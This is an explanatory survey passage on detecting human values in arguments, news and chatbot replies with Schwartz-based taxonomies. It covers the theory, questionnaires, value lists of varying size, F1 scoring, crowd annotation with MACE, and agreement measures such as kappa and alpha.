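# Detecting values in text and in chatbot replies with Schwartz-based taxonomies

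## What values are and what it means to detect them in text

Value detection is the task of reading a passage and marking which human values it appeals to, such as safety, freedom, or care for one's family. Researchers do this with a value taxonomy, which is a fixed list of defined values. The best-known lists come from the theory of basic human values, which Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began to publish in the late 1980s. Schwartz wanted to explain what people care about, and tested the theory with questionnaires. Others have since applied it to written arguments, news articles, party manifestos, and chatbot replies.

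In a questionnaire, people report what matters to them. A value label on a passage instead records which values the passage appeals to, and the writer may not care about those values.

### What counts as a value

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) lists five features of values on which researchers widely agree. A value (1) is a belief, (2) concerns which goals or ways of behaving are desirable, (3) holds across situations, (4) serves as a standard for choosing and judging actions, people and events, and (5) has a rank relative to other values, so that a person's values form a system of priorities.

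By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Thirst lacks the first feature because it is a bodily need, and a person can want water without believing anything about what is desirable. Thirst also provides no standard for judging a neighbour or a law. A preference for blue ties lacks the third feature because it applies to only one kind of object. Someone who values security can apply it to a job offer, a dark street and an immigration bill, and can weigh it against freedom when the two conflict.

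*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) includes a sixth feature: the relative importance of all the values relevant to an action guides whether a person takes it. Going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes depends on the trade-off between these values, so knowing that they value tradition is not enough to predict whether they will go.

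The same features describe how an argument works on a reader. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) lists 54 values for labelling written arguments. It gives the example of a claim that social media is good for us because it makes life much easier, even if it makes people less polite. To follow the claim, a reader has to recognise the belief that a comfortable life is desirable in general. To accept it, the reader also has to rank comfort above politeness.

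### Ten values, later nineteen

The five features describe the form that all values share, but not their content. Schwartz derived the content of ten basic values from three things that every person and society has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinating with others, and what groups need to survive and run smoothly. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, because people who live together must hold back impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from an individual's need for mastery and from the need for autonomy in dealing with others.

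*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of values into 19 narrower ones, called the refined values. The table shows how the two sets correspond and how both fit into four broad groups, called higher-order values.

| Basic value | Central goal | Refined values | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
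| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Not divided | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Not divided | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Not divided | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status; control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face | Self-enhancement (face borders on conservation) |
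| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social expectations | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility | Conservation (humility borders on self-transcendence) |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
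| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

"Face" means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation. "Concern" means commitment to equality and justice for everyone, including strangers, which separates universalism from benevolence.

The finer division is useful when two parts of a basic value predict different attitudes. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration does harm, but concern for one's own safety did not. A single security score would have hidden this difference. To test all 19 values, they gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries, and the answers supported treating the values as distinct.

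Schwartz concedes that nobody can definitively settle whether the list of ten value types is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought the survey had missed, and these correlated with the existing ten types as expected. A possible eleventh type, spirituality (finding meaning in life, inner harmony), meets the formal definition, but Schwartz doubted that it follows from the three universal requirements or that all cultures recognise it. Schwartz and colleagues also found that health clustered with neither kind of security, and suggested that it may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures.

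### The circle

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, in the order of the table, so that universalism, the last value, is next to self-direction, the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so an action that serves one tends to serve the other. Power and achievement, for example, both involve social superiority and esteem, while universalism and self-direction both involve relying on one's own judgement and being comfortable with diversity. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because acting on one gets in the way of the other. Pursuing personal success is likely to obstruct helping people in need, and a taste for novelty is hard to combine with keeping up inherited customs.

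Two oppositions summarize the circle. Openness to change (independent thought, readiness for new experience) opposes conservation (order, self-restriction, keeping things as they are), and self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) opposes self-transcendence (the welfare of others). Schwartz (2022) describes both as conflicts that people everywhere experience.

The evidence for the circle comes from how ratings vary across people. If people who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly, a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling places the two values close together on a map and places values with opposed patterns far apart. The 1994 article drew on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. In Schwartz's later proposal, answers from 64,271 respondents in 67 countries broadly reproduced the predicted arrangement.

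Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes a laboratory game with 90 students in which the opposition between benevolence and power was visible in behaviour. Each student could cooperate by giving up a small gain so that a partner received the maximum. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. The rate was between 35% and 43% in the other three groups, which included students who rated both values high.

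The values on the circle form a continuum, and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz expected neighbouring values to mix in real data. A sentence praising law-abiding streets could reasonably be labelled societal security or conformity to rules, so annotators have to set a sharper boundary than the one in the theory. The distances around the circle may also be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not necessarily the one it conflicts with most.

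The circle predicts that few people will rank both stimulation and tradition at the top. Both values can still appear in the same paragraph, because a text that weighs a conflict between them will usually mention both.

### How questionnaires measure the values people hold

The Schwartz Value Survey shows people 56 or 57 value words, each with a short explanation, and asks how important each is as a guiding principle in their life. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important), with −1 for anything opposed to the respondent's values. Many people find the abstract words hard, so Schwartz also devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and asks "How much like you is this person?" The six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Respondents never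 have to think about values as such. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, and the version for the refined values has 57 portraits, three for each value.

Raw ratings are hard to compare between people because some people rate nearly everything as important and others rate few things that way. Suppose Ana rates security 6 and averages 5.5 over all items, while Ben rates it 4 and averages 3. Ana's raw score is higher, but subtracting each person's mean, which is called centring, gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 1, so security is a higher priority for Ben than for Ana. Schwartz bases this correction on the definition of values, in which trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups on the 21-item scale.

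Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's mean rating may reflect more than a habit of ticking high or low boxes, because someone who rates many values highly may really be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. Centring removes that information. It can also change results considerably. In a meta-analysis they discuss, the correlation between valuing power and agreeableness was −0.57 in studies with centred ratings and −0.25 in studies with raw ones. The two figures measure different things, since the centred one concerns power relative to the person's other values. Likewise, a centred score of zero means that a value is of average importance to that person, not that the person is indifferent to it.

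### Held, expressed and attributed values

Questionnaires are meant to measure held values, which are a person's priorities, while text gives access to expressed values, which are the ones a passage appeals to, promotes or opposes. A passage can express a value without naming it. Kiesel and colleagues speak of values "behind" an argument and give the example of a demand that anyone who commits a crime should face prosecution, whether or not they felt forced into it. The argument contains no value word, but it persuades only if the audience connects it with something like proper behaviour or a safe country.

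The connection between a value and how people express it also varies with place and context. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann et al., 2026), which presents a large collection of political texts with expert value labels, cites research finding that Brazilians associate environmental protection with saving water and Britons with recycling. This variation is one reason counting words from a fixed list works poorly. The word "party" may refer to politics or to a night out, and "freedom of" can carry a different value from "freedom to". One writer may also present a policy as securing freedom while another presents it as a threat to safety, so *ValuesML* records whether a text shows a value as attained or constrained.

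Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how well the values people hold can be inferred from the values they express. Twenty people chatted with a bot over several weeks, and a language model then read each person's chats and predicted their answers to the 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched the real answers moderately well, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Participants objected that it relied too heavily on what they happened to have said. When they compared a chart based on the predictions with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. The sample is small and young, but the problem is general, because casual talk covers some of the things a person cares about more than others.

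An attributed value is one that a researcher ascribes to a chatbot based on its replies. In an early study, *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) repeatedly prompted ChatGPT with questionnaire items, value names and value definitions from Schwartz's theory, then searched the replies for value content with a dictionary of value-related words. Such a study observes expressed values, and any claim about the chatbot's own priorities is a further inference. If a user asks for help with a traditional wedding, the reply will mention tradition often, mostly because of the question. A label can show that a reply treats something as desirable, but it cannot show on its own that the chatbot would apply that standard in other situations or rank it above a competing value, as the definition of a value requires.

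### How to score a detector

A detector is a trained classifier or a prompted language model that assigns value labels to text. The task is multi-label classification, which means the detector gives a separate yes or no for every value on the list, and a text may receive several labels or none. In the data of Kiesel and colleagues, for example, the argument that austerity will reduce a country's deficit has three labels: having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible.

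Researchers compare the detector's labels with those of human annotators, who do not always agree among themselves. Two quantities matter for each value. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are correct. Recall is the share of texts containing the value that the detector finds. A detector can buy either at the cost of the other, by marking almost nothing or almost everything, so F1 combines them:

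F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high. Take 100 replies and two values, one common and one rare:

| Value | Replies with the value | Replies marked | Correct marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Humility | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for all values, which here is 0.50. It gives humility the same weight as security, though humility appears only a fifth as often. Pooling all the marks before calculating F1 would give 0.63, because security, the more common value, would dominate. Accuracy would be even more misleading. The detector is right about humility in 96 of the 100 replies, but a detector that never marked humility would also be right in 96, and its F1 for humility would be zero.

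Most values are rare in the texts this field studies. In the American arguments that Kiesel and colleagues collected, "being just" appears in 25% and "being neat and tidy" in 0.2%. Their first classifiers reached F1 scores of up to 0.81 but averaged 0.25, so readers can tell little from a single overall score about whether a detector can find a particular value.

Researchers write a list of values and define each one, and annotators apply the list by hand to a sample of texts. A detector trained or tested on those labels then marks values in far more text than people could read, including chatbot replies. An assistant's value profile is the set of rates at which each value appears in its replies.

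## Building the value list: definitions, contained labels and levels

Schwartz wrote his value items for people rating themselves. Annotators need a list that covers the values texts appeal to, with definitions clear enough that two annotators choose the same label for a passage. Kiesel and colleagues built the list of 54 values that much of the later work reuses or adapts.

### Where the 54 values come from

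Forty-five of the 54 values come from the Schwartz Value Survey. To find gaps, Kiesel and colleagues compared Schwartz's refined theory with three other widely used lists and checked them against a sample of arguments. The three lists were the Rokeach Value Survey of 1973, which contains 36 values; the Life Values Inventory, which contains 14 and is used by counsellors and therapists; and the World Values Survey, which has collected people's priorities since 1981. From this comparison, they added nine values: privacy, being intellectual, courage, a comfortable life, behaving properly, a secure family, being loving, being logical and having an objective view. Courage appears on one of the three other lists, and the remaining eight each appear on two.

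Kiesel and colleagues left out lists with a narrow purpose, such as one of 66 values for managers' decisions and one of nine values for consumer research. They also left out an inventory that merges twelve earlier schemes into 16 values, because it is coarser than Schwartz's theory throughout.

Seven of the additions fit into existing categories. Privacy, for example, went into "Self-direction: action". Being logical and having an objective view do not follow directly from the universal needs behind Schwartz's theory, so they got a new category, "Universalism: objectivity". It sits on the circle between tolerance, which involves considering other people's views, and independent thought. The argument for this position is based on what the values mean. The questionnaire study that supported the 19 refined values did not include objectivity, so it did not test whether people who value objectivity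 also value tolerance and independent thought.

Arguments often appeal to objectivity and logic. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the original collection to 9,324 arguments. Of these, 13% appeal to having an objective view and 12% to being logical, which puts both in the top third of the 54 values by frequency.

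Every label begins with "Be" or "Have", following Rokeach's distinction between instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, and terminal values, which are end states. Any label can therefore complete the sentence "It is good to…", and an annotator can ask whether an argument relies on that sentence. The form makes some labels clumsy, such as "Be choosing own goals".

Renaming an item can also change what it covers. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) lists "Reciprocation of favors" among the original survey items for security. In the taxonomy this became "Have no debts", whose description covers both returning favours and avoiding indebtedness. Annotators then applied it to an argument about a national budget deficit, which has little to do with returning favours.

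While labelling the first 5,270 arguments, annotators could report values they thought were missing. They sent in 48 suggestions, including "be humane", "be fair" and "be modern". Kiesel and colleagues found that existing values, alone or in combination, covered most of these, and concluded that the descriptions of existing values needed extending more than the list did. This is decent evidence of coverage, but all the annotators were in the United States and would mainly have noticed missing values that are familiar there. Extending a description also makes it more likely that the same text will fit two values.

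### What an entry contains

Each category has a one-sentence definition and a set of contained labels, and each label comes with examples of the arguments it covers. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* (2023), the website of a contest in which teams built detectors for this taxonomy, gives all 20 entries. Here are three of them, shortened:

| Category and definition | Contained label | Arguments it covers |
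|---|---|---|
| **Self-direction: action** (determining one's own actions) | Be choosing own goals | Letting people decide what is best for them and follow their dreams |
| | Be independent | Letting people make plans without asking for consent |
| | Have freedom of action | Letting people do what they want |
| | Have privacy | Private spaces, time alone, less surveillance, control over what one discloses |
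| **Security: personal** (a secure immediate environment) | Have a sense of belonging | Joining and staying in groups whose members care for each other |
| | Have good health | Avoiding disease; physical and mental well-being |
| | Have no debts | Avoiding indebtedness; returning favours |
| | Be neat and tidy | Cleanliness and order |
| | Have a comfortable life | A sufficient income, no money worries, prosperity, more happiness in general |
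| **Universalism: objectivity** (seeking the truth and thinking without bias) | Be logical | Numbers over gut feeling, consistent reasoning, the scientific method |
| | Have an objective view | Neutrality, weighing pros and cons, giving people the means to decide well |

Much of a value's definition is in its contained labels. An annotator who read only "a secure immediate environment" would probably not think of club membership, but the label for belonging makes it clear that membership counts.

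The categories differ a lot in size. Hedonism and "Power: resources" contain one label each, while achievement, "Security: personal" and "Benevolence: caring" contain five each. A category counts as present when any of its labels is present, which partly explains why personal security turns up more often than hedonism.

### How a label passes upwards

Annotators use only the 54 narrow values, which form Level 1. Above it are three broader levels. The table also gives macro-F1 on the American test arguments for BERT, a language model that Kiesel and colleagues trained as a classifier, and for a rule that assigns every label to every text.

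| Level | What it contains | Labels | F1, BERT | F1, marking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow values, such as "Have equality" | 54 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Value categories, such as "Universalism: concern" | 20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Higher-order values, such as self-transcendence | 4 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 4a | Personal focus or social focus | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4b | Growth or self-protection | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

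Level 4a separates values that concern oneself from values that concern other people and society. Level 4b separates values that people pursue when they are free of anxiety from values that help them avoid it.

A text that receives a Level 1 label automatically receives all of that label's parents. One argument in the dataset is that South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown was too strict because the economic damage fell hardest on people who were already vulnerable. Annotators gave it three labels: "Have a comfortable life", "Have a stable society" and "Have equality". At Level 2 these become "Security: personal", "Security: societal" and "Universalism: concern". At Level 3 the first two become conservation and the third becomes self-transcendence. At Level 4 the argument receives all four labels: personal focus and self-protection from "Have a comfortable life", and social focus and growth from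 "Have equality".

Some labels are exceptions to the tree structure because they have two parents. At Level 3, "Have pleasure" belongs to both openness to change and self-enhancement. At Level 4b, the achievement labels belong to both of the level's categories, so marking a text with "Have success" alone places it in both.

Most arguments carry both labels of a Level 4 pair, although the pairs are supposed to be dichotomies. The crude rule's precision equals the average share of texts that carry a label, which was 0.85 at Level 4a and 0.92 at Level 4b. Because each of these levels has only two labels, at least about 70% of the test arguments must have both a personal and a social focus, and at least about 84% must involve both growth and self-protection. The high F1 scores in the lower rows of the table therefore mean very little. In those rows, BERT did no better than the crude rule, which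 ignores the text, and at Level 3 it did slightly worse.

Kiesel and colleagues also point out that values change each other's meaning. In the lockdown argument, the appeal to equality gives the comfortable life a social focus, because the argument concerns the comfort of vulnerable people. The comfortable life still falls under personal focus in the tree, because each label's parents are assigned separately.

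Converting specific labels to broader categories can hide mistakes as well as information. In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied all 54 labels to news articles, asked models to predict only Level 1, and converted the answers to Level 2 by a fixed rule. For a passage about worshippers arriving for prayers at the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, the correct label was "Be holding religious faith", but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also predicted "Be respecting traditions" and "Have a sense of belonging". At Level 2, "Be respecting traditions" no longer counts as an error, because it falls under the category tradition, as does the correct label. "Have a sense of belonging" is still wrong, because it falls under personal security. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher Level 2 scores mainly to this merging of close labels.

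Using broad groups to predict specific values is less reliable. Kiesel and colleagues had suggested that classifiers might do better by using the hierarchy. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested a strict version of this idea on 74,000 English sentences. Their system first predicted a broad group and then allowed only the values inside it. This did not consistently improve detection of the 19 refined values. For instance, if the first step wrongly rules out conservation, the second cannot detect security or tradition, even if the sentence plainly expresses them.

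### What "Level 1" means in other work

Kiesel and colleagues number their levels from narrow to broad, so Level 1 is the 54 narrow values and Level 2 is the categories that contain them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) numbers its levels from broad to narrow. Level 1 is the four higher-order values, Level 2 holds values such as benevolence and security, and Level 3 holds subdivisions such as "Benevolence: caring". A "Level 1 value" can therefore be as specific as "Be polite" in Kiesel and colleagues' scheme, or as broad as conservation in *VALUEFLOW*.

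A third convention numbers the finest layer 0, so Level 1 is the second-finest. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, puts the values it extracts from the texts at Level 0 and its four broadest groups at Level 3. *Values in the Wild* (2025), which sorts 3,307 values from an AI assistant's replies, also puts its 266 "first-level" clusters one step above the individual values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reuses those clusters as "L1 values".

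The number of labels is usually a better guide than the level, but lists of the same length are not always interchangeable. *Value FULCRA* (2023) labels chatbot replies with 54 value items under Schwartz's dimensions, a list it produced by removing items with no clear link to a dimension. Kiesel and colleagues also list 54 values, but they started with a core of 45 and added nine.

The taxonomies also differ in how many higher-order parents they give some values. Kim and colleagues give hedonism, humility and face two each, while Kiesel and colleagues give two only to pleasure. A text labelled with humility adds to two higher-order totals under Kim and colleagues' scheme but only one under Kiesel and colleagues', so the totals are not comparable even where the group names match.

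### Ten, 19, 20 or 54 values

A list of ten values is the easiest to apply, because each label has more examples and an annotator can keep all the definitions in mind. ValueNet, a dataset that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compare with their own, uses ten values for 21,000 one-sentence descriptions of ordinary situations, such as whether to say "I miss mom". But a ten-value list has only one security label for both personal safety, such as a locked front door, and national security, such as a country's borders.

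The list of 19 keeps that distinction and matches Schwartz's refined questionnaire, so researchers can compare text labels with survey answers for each value. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, used the list for political texts partly because of its detail. They preferred it to Moral Foundations Theory, which is built on broad concerns such as care, loyalty and purity and has no counterpart to personal or societal security.

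The list of 20 values adds objectivity, a category that covers arguments from evidence. It is also the level that others have reused most directly. The 2023 contest scored detectors on it, the *Human Value Detection Dataset* offers it as the default label set, and *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) adopts it for conversations with people in distress. Results for objectivity have no direct equivalent in Schwartz's surveys, and the 2024 contest returned to 19 values.

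The list of 54 values is the most concrete. Annotators can judge "Have no debts" more directly than "a secure immediate environment". Forty-one of the labels correspond to items in the World Values Survey, which has data from 51 territories, so researchers could compare the values in a region's texts with those its people report. Researchers can also merge fine labels later, but they cannot split a coarse label without reading the texts again. However, annotators have to make 54 decisions per text, and Kiesel and colleagues traced most disagreement between their annotators to the effort of judging so many values at once.

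Detectors score higher on the shorter list, but so does the rule that marks every label as present. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on both layers, its macro-F1 was 0.38 on the 54 values and 0.53 on the 20 categories. The rule scored 0.13 and 0.26, so the model's lead was nearly the same on both lists, at 0.25 and 0.27.

Labeling with the 54 values and reporting the 20 categories, as the 2023 contest did, works best for most purposes. For comparing results with Schwartz's questionnaires, the 19 values are a better fit.

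### Overlapping definitions

"Be choosing own goals" and "Have freedom of action" are hard to tell apart, but confusing them makes no difference at Level 2 because both belong to "Self-direction: action". Overlap between categories is a bigger problem. An argument that a policy will make people prosperous fits both "Have wealth", in "Power: resources", and "Have a comfortable life", in "Security: personal", so the annotator's choice of label determines whether the text counts towards self-enhancement or conservation. Similarly, "Have an objective view" includes giving people the means to make informed decisions, which is close to the freedom to figure things out for oneself in "Self-direction: thought".

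The usual remedy is a rule for each boundary. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) adds several to the definitions of the 19 values:

- A value refers to personal security or "Benevolence: caring" when it concerns individuals, family or friends. When it concerns a wider group, the label is societal security or "Universalism: concern".
- Societal security is about preventing threats and preserving stability, while "Universalism: concern" is about empathy and justice. A sentence about protecting refugees could fall under either, depending on the motive it conveys.
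- Words such as "budget" or "costs" do not make a sentence about "Power: resources". The money has to matter to the reasoning, as when a writer objects that costs are out of control.
- Achievement concerns performance, and "Power: resources" concerns money and possessions.

These rules make labels more consistent within a study, but they can change what a category means between studies. An example is the claim that a city should open more clinics so that fewer residents fall ill. The taxonomy of 54 values places "Have good health" under personal security, regardless of whose health it is. Under the 2024 rules, the same claim falls under societal security because it concerns a whole population.

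Mirzakhmedova and colleagues included 80 arguments from *New York Times* editorials about the pandemic, and personal security was by far the most frequent category among them. Many of those arguments would probably change category under the later rules. A researcher who found personal security less often in a newer dataset would have to check the guidelines before concluding anything about the writers.

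Another remedy is to state in each definition what it excludes. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses Schwartz's ten values to label advice from chatbots. Its definition of stimulation excludes learning or trying something new unless excitement or challenge is itself the goal, and its definition of hedonism excludes comfort and stress reduction unless enjoyment is the main aim. Without these limits, nearly any suggestion to take up a hobby would count as both. The wording came from repeatedly comparing human annotators' labels with those of a prompted model, after which the two agreed at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement, so a fair amount of disagreement remained.

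Definitions can also overlap because their writers tried to make them reasonable. If honesty is defined as "telling the truth while still being compassionate", a text can match it through compassion alone. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* says that a definition should name only what the value promotes and leave the limits on it to other values. That advice was for steering a model towards a value, but it applies equally well to annotation.

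### Values too rare to learn

Ten of the 54 values appear in fewer than 2% of the 9,324 arguments. "Be neat and tidy" appears in 0.3%, or about 30 arguments, and "Have loyalty towards friends" in 0.4%. The test set of the original American data had no examples of "Be neat and tidy", so Kiesel and colleagues left that value out of their evaluation.

Adding data helps with rare values only if the new data contains them. Wang and colleagues estimated how often each value appeared in their first batch of news, then used keywords to search for articles on the rare ones, and added 1,110 articles from a further crawl. Some of the 54 values were still sparse.

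Merging labels into categories reduces the problem but does not remove it. The winning system of the 2023 contest reached an F1 of 0.84 on "Universalism: nature" but 0.22 on stimulation and 0.19 on humility. Rarity alone does not explain such gaps. The same system scored 0.61 on "Conformity: interpersonal", although about 4% of test arguments appealed to it, compared with about 5% for humility. These percentages follow from the scores of the baseline that assigns every value to every argument.

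Kiesel and colleagues suggested that frequent values might be easier to find because people have a more developed vocabulary for them. Vocabulary may also explain this contrast. Politeness and respect for elders are fairly recognisable topics, but humility combines modesty with the acceptance of fate, and its description also includes giving back to society. A classifier therefore has to learn several unrelated ways of talking about humility from few examples.

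The problem is worse with single sentences. In the political texts that Yeste and Rosso studied, about half the sentences express none of the 19 values and only 6% express more than one. Humility is among the rarest values, and the top entry in the 2024 contest, which used the same collection, scored 0.00 on humility. Such a detector will find almost no humility in any set of texts, even if the writers express it.

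## Annotating values by hand

Researchers use hand-assigned labels both to train detectors and to score them. If two careful readers choose different values for the same passage, a detector can match only one of them. A detector's F1 score therefore depends partly on how the annotators worked and how often they agreed.

### Fifty-four questions per argument

Kiesel and colleagues published their 5,270 labelled arguments as a dataset called Webis-ArgValues-22. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise and a stance for or against the conclusion. Most of the arguments (5,020) came from an older collection of short arguments that online workers had written about 71 controversial topics. The other 250 came from an African news site, a Chinese question-and-answer site and an Indian site that helps people prepare for group discussions.

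The annotation screen presented each argument as a scenario in which someone argues for or against the conclusion by stating the premise. Below the scenario were the question "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" and a candidate answer, such as "Because it is good to have privacy". The annotator answered yes or no for each of the 54 values. The order of the values differed between annotators so that no value always came last, but each annotator saw the same order throughout and could learn it.

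One of the Chinese arguments is that we should protect privacy online because fraud gangs use leaked personal data to gain people's trust. Its final labels are "Have privacy", "Have a stable society" and "Be compliant". Nothing in the argument is about obeying rules, but someone defending it might well say that people should follow the law. The word "might" makes the test generous, because the annotator only has to find a justification plausible. To limit the number of labels, annotators were told that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid marking more than ten.

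Kiesel and colleagues hired annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They first limited each worker to three tasks, checked the results by hand and rejected 5% of them because the workers had ignored the instructions. They then chose 27 people to do most of the work. At least three people annotated each argument, which produced about 850,000 yes/no judgements. Annotators spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. Three seconds is enough to rule out "Be protecting the environment" for an argument about fraud, but not to think hard about whether "Be compliant" or "Be behaving properly" fits better.

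### Combining the votes

When their three annotators disagreed, Kiesel and colleagues used MACE, a program that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable, rather than a simpler majority vote. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed MACE to deal with workers who click through tasks for the money (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013).

MACE is a statistical model of how annotators produce their answers. In the model, each item has a true label that nobody has observed. An annotator makes an effort on an item and gives the true label with some probability, called the annotator's trustworthiness. Otherwise the annotator answers from habit regardless of the item, for instance by nearly always clicking yes. The program starts with random guesses about the annotators and uses them to estimate the true labels. It then re-estimates each annotator's trustworthiness from those labels,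 and repeats the two steps.

Suppose annotator A has a trustworthiness of 0.9 and says yes half the time when answering from habit. B and C each have a trustworthiness of 0.3 and say yes 80% of the time when answering from habit. For one argument, A says no to "Have privacy" while B and C say yes.

- If the value is present, A's no must come from habit (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). B and C each say yes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The three answers together have a probability of 0.05 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.037.
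- If the value is absent, A says no with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. B and C say yes only from habit (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56). Together this gives 0.95 × 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.298.

MACE treats presence and absence as equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the value is absent is 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.037), or 89%. MACE therefore outputs "no", although two of the three annotators said "yes".

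Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on tasks for which experts had supplied the correct answers. When annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, MACE recovered 93% of the correct labels and majority voting recovered 90%. On two other tasks, the methods were within a percentage point of each other.

MACE assumes that any annotator who makes an effort gets the right answer, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic. This assumption matters more for values than for simple factual questions. If a conscientious annotator understands humility differently from everyone else, MACE treats the difference as carelessness and gives that person less weight. Kiesel and colleagues ran MACE separately for each value, so the lower weight would apply only to humility, not to the other 53 values.

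Some results still needed correcting by hand. MACE assigned more than ten values to each of 48 arguments, and Kiesel and colleagues kept only the five to seven most prevalent. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues extended the dataset, one of them, an expert on values, reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers had disagreed.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Like accuracy, it is misleading for rare values: two people who almost never mark humility will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

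κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own rate of yes answers but distributed them at random. Kappa is 0 if they agree no more often than this. Here are two examples:

| | Common value | Rare value |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 10 | 100 |
| Both say yes | 3 | 1 |
| Both say no | 5 | 95 |
| Only the first says yes | 1 | 2 |
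| Only the second says yes | 1 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Chance agreement | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.31 |

For the common value, each annotator says yes to four of the ten utterances, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. For the rare value, each says yes to three of the hundred, so chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94. An agreement of 96% is therefore barely better than chance for the rare value.

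Hovy and colleagues object that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one label is much more common than the others. In this example, though, the low kappa seems fair, because the annotators agreed on only one of the five utterances in which at least one of them found the rare value. If we treat one annotator as a detector and the other as the reference, F1 for the rare value is 0.33, compared with 0.75 for the common value.

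A bigger problem is that kappa is unstable for rare values. If one annotator changed a single no to a yes, and this raised the number of utterances marked by both annotators from one to two, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.56. A reliable kappa for a rare value requires many examples of that value.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and works with more than two annotators and with missing answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the two examples, alpha is 0.60 and 0.32, close to the kappa values. Researchers often cite an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for usable labels.

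Kiesel and colleagues reported an average alpha of 0.49 across the values, well below that threshold. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues repeated the procedure on 4,780 new arguments with 13 of the original 27 annotators and got an alpha of 0.41. The new material included Islamic religious texts and newspaper editorials, which may have been harder to judge.

The number of options also affects how to read these figures. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 Russian texts. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts, which gives a kappa of 0.58. The first example above had the same kappa with 80% agreement, because chance agreement is only about 10% with ten options. In 95% of cases, at least one of the two people chose the dataset's reference label, so many disagreements were probably between a main reading and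 a plausible second one.

### Experts marking passages

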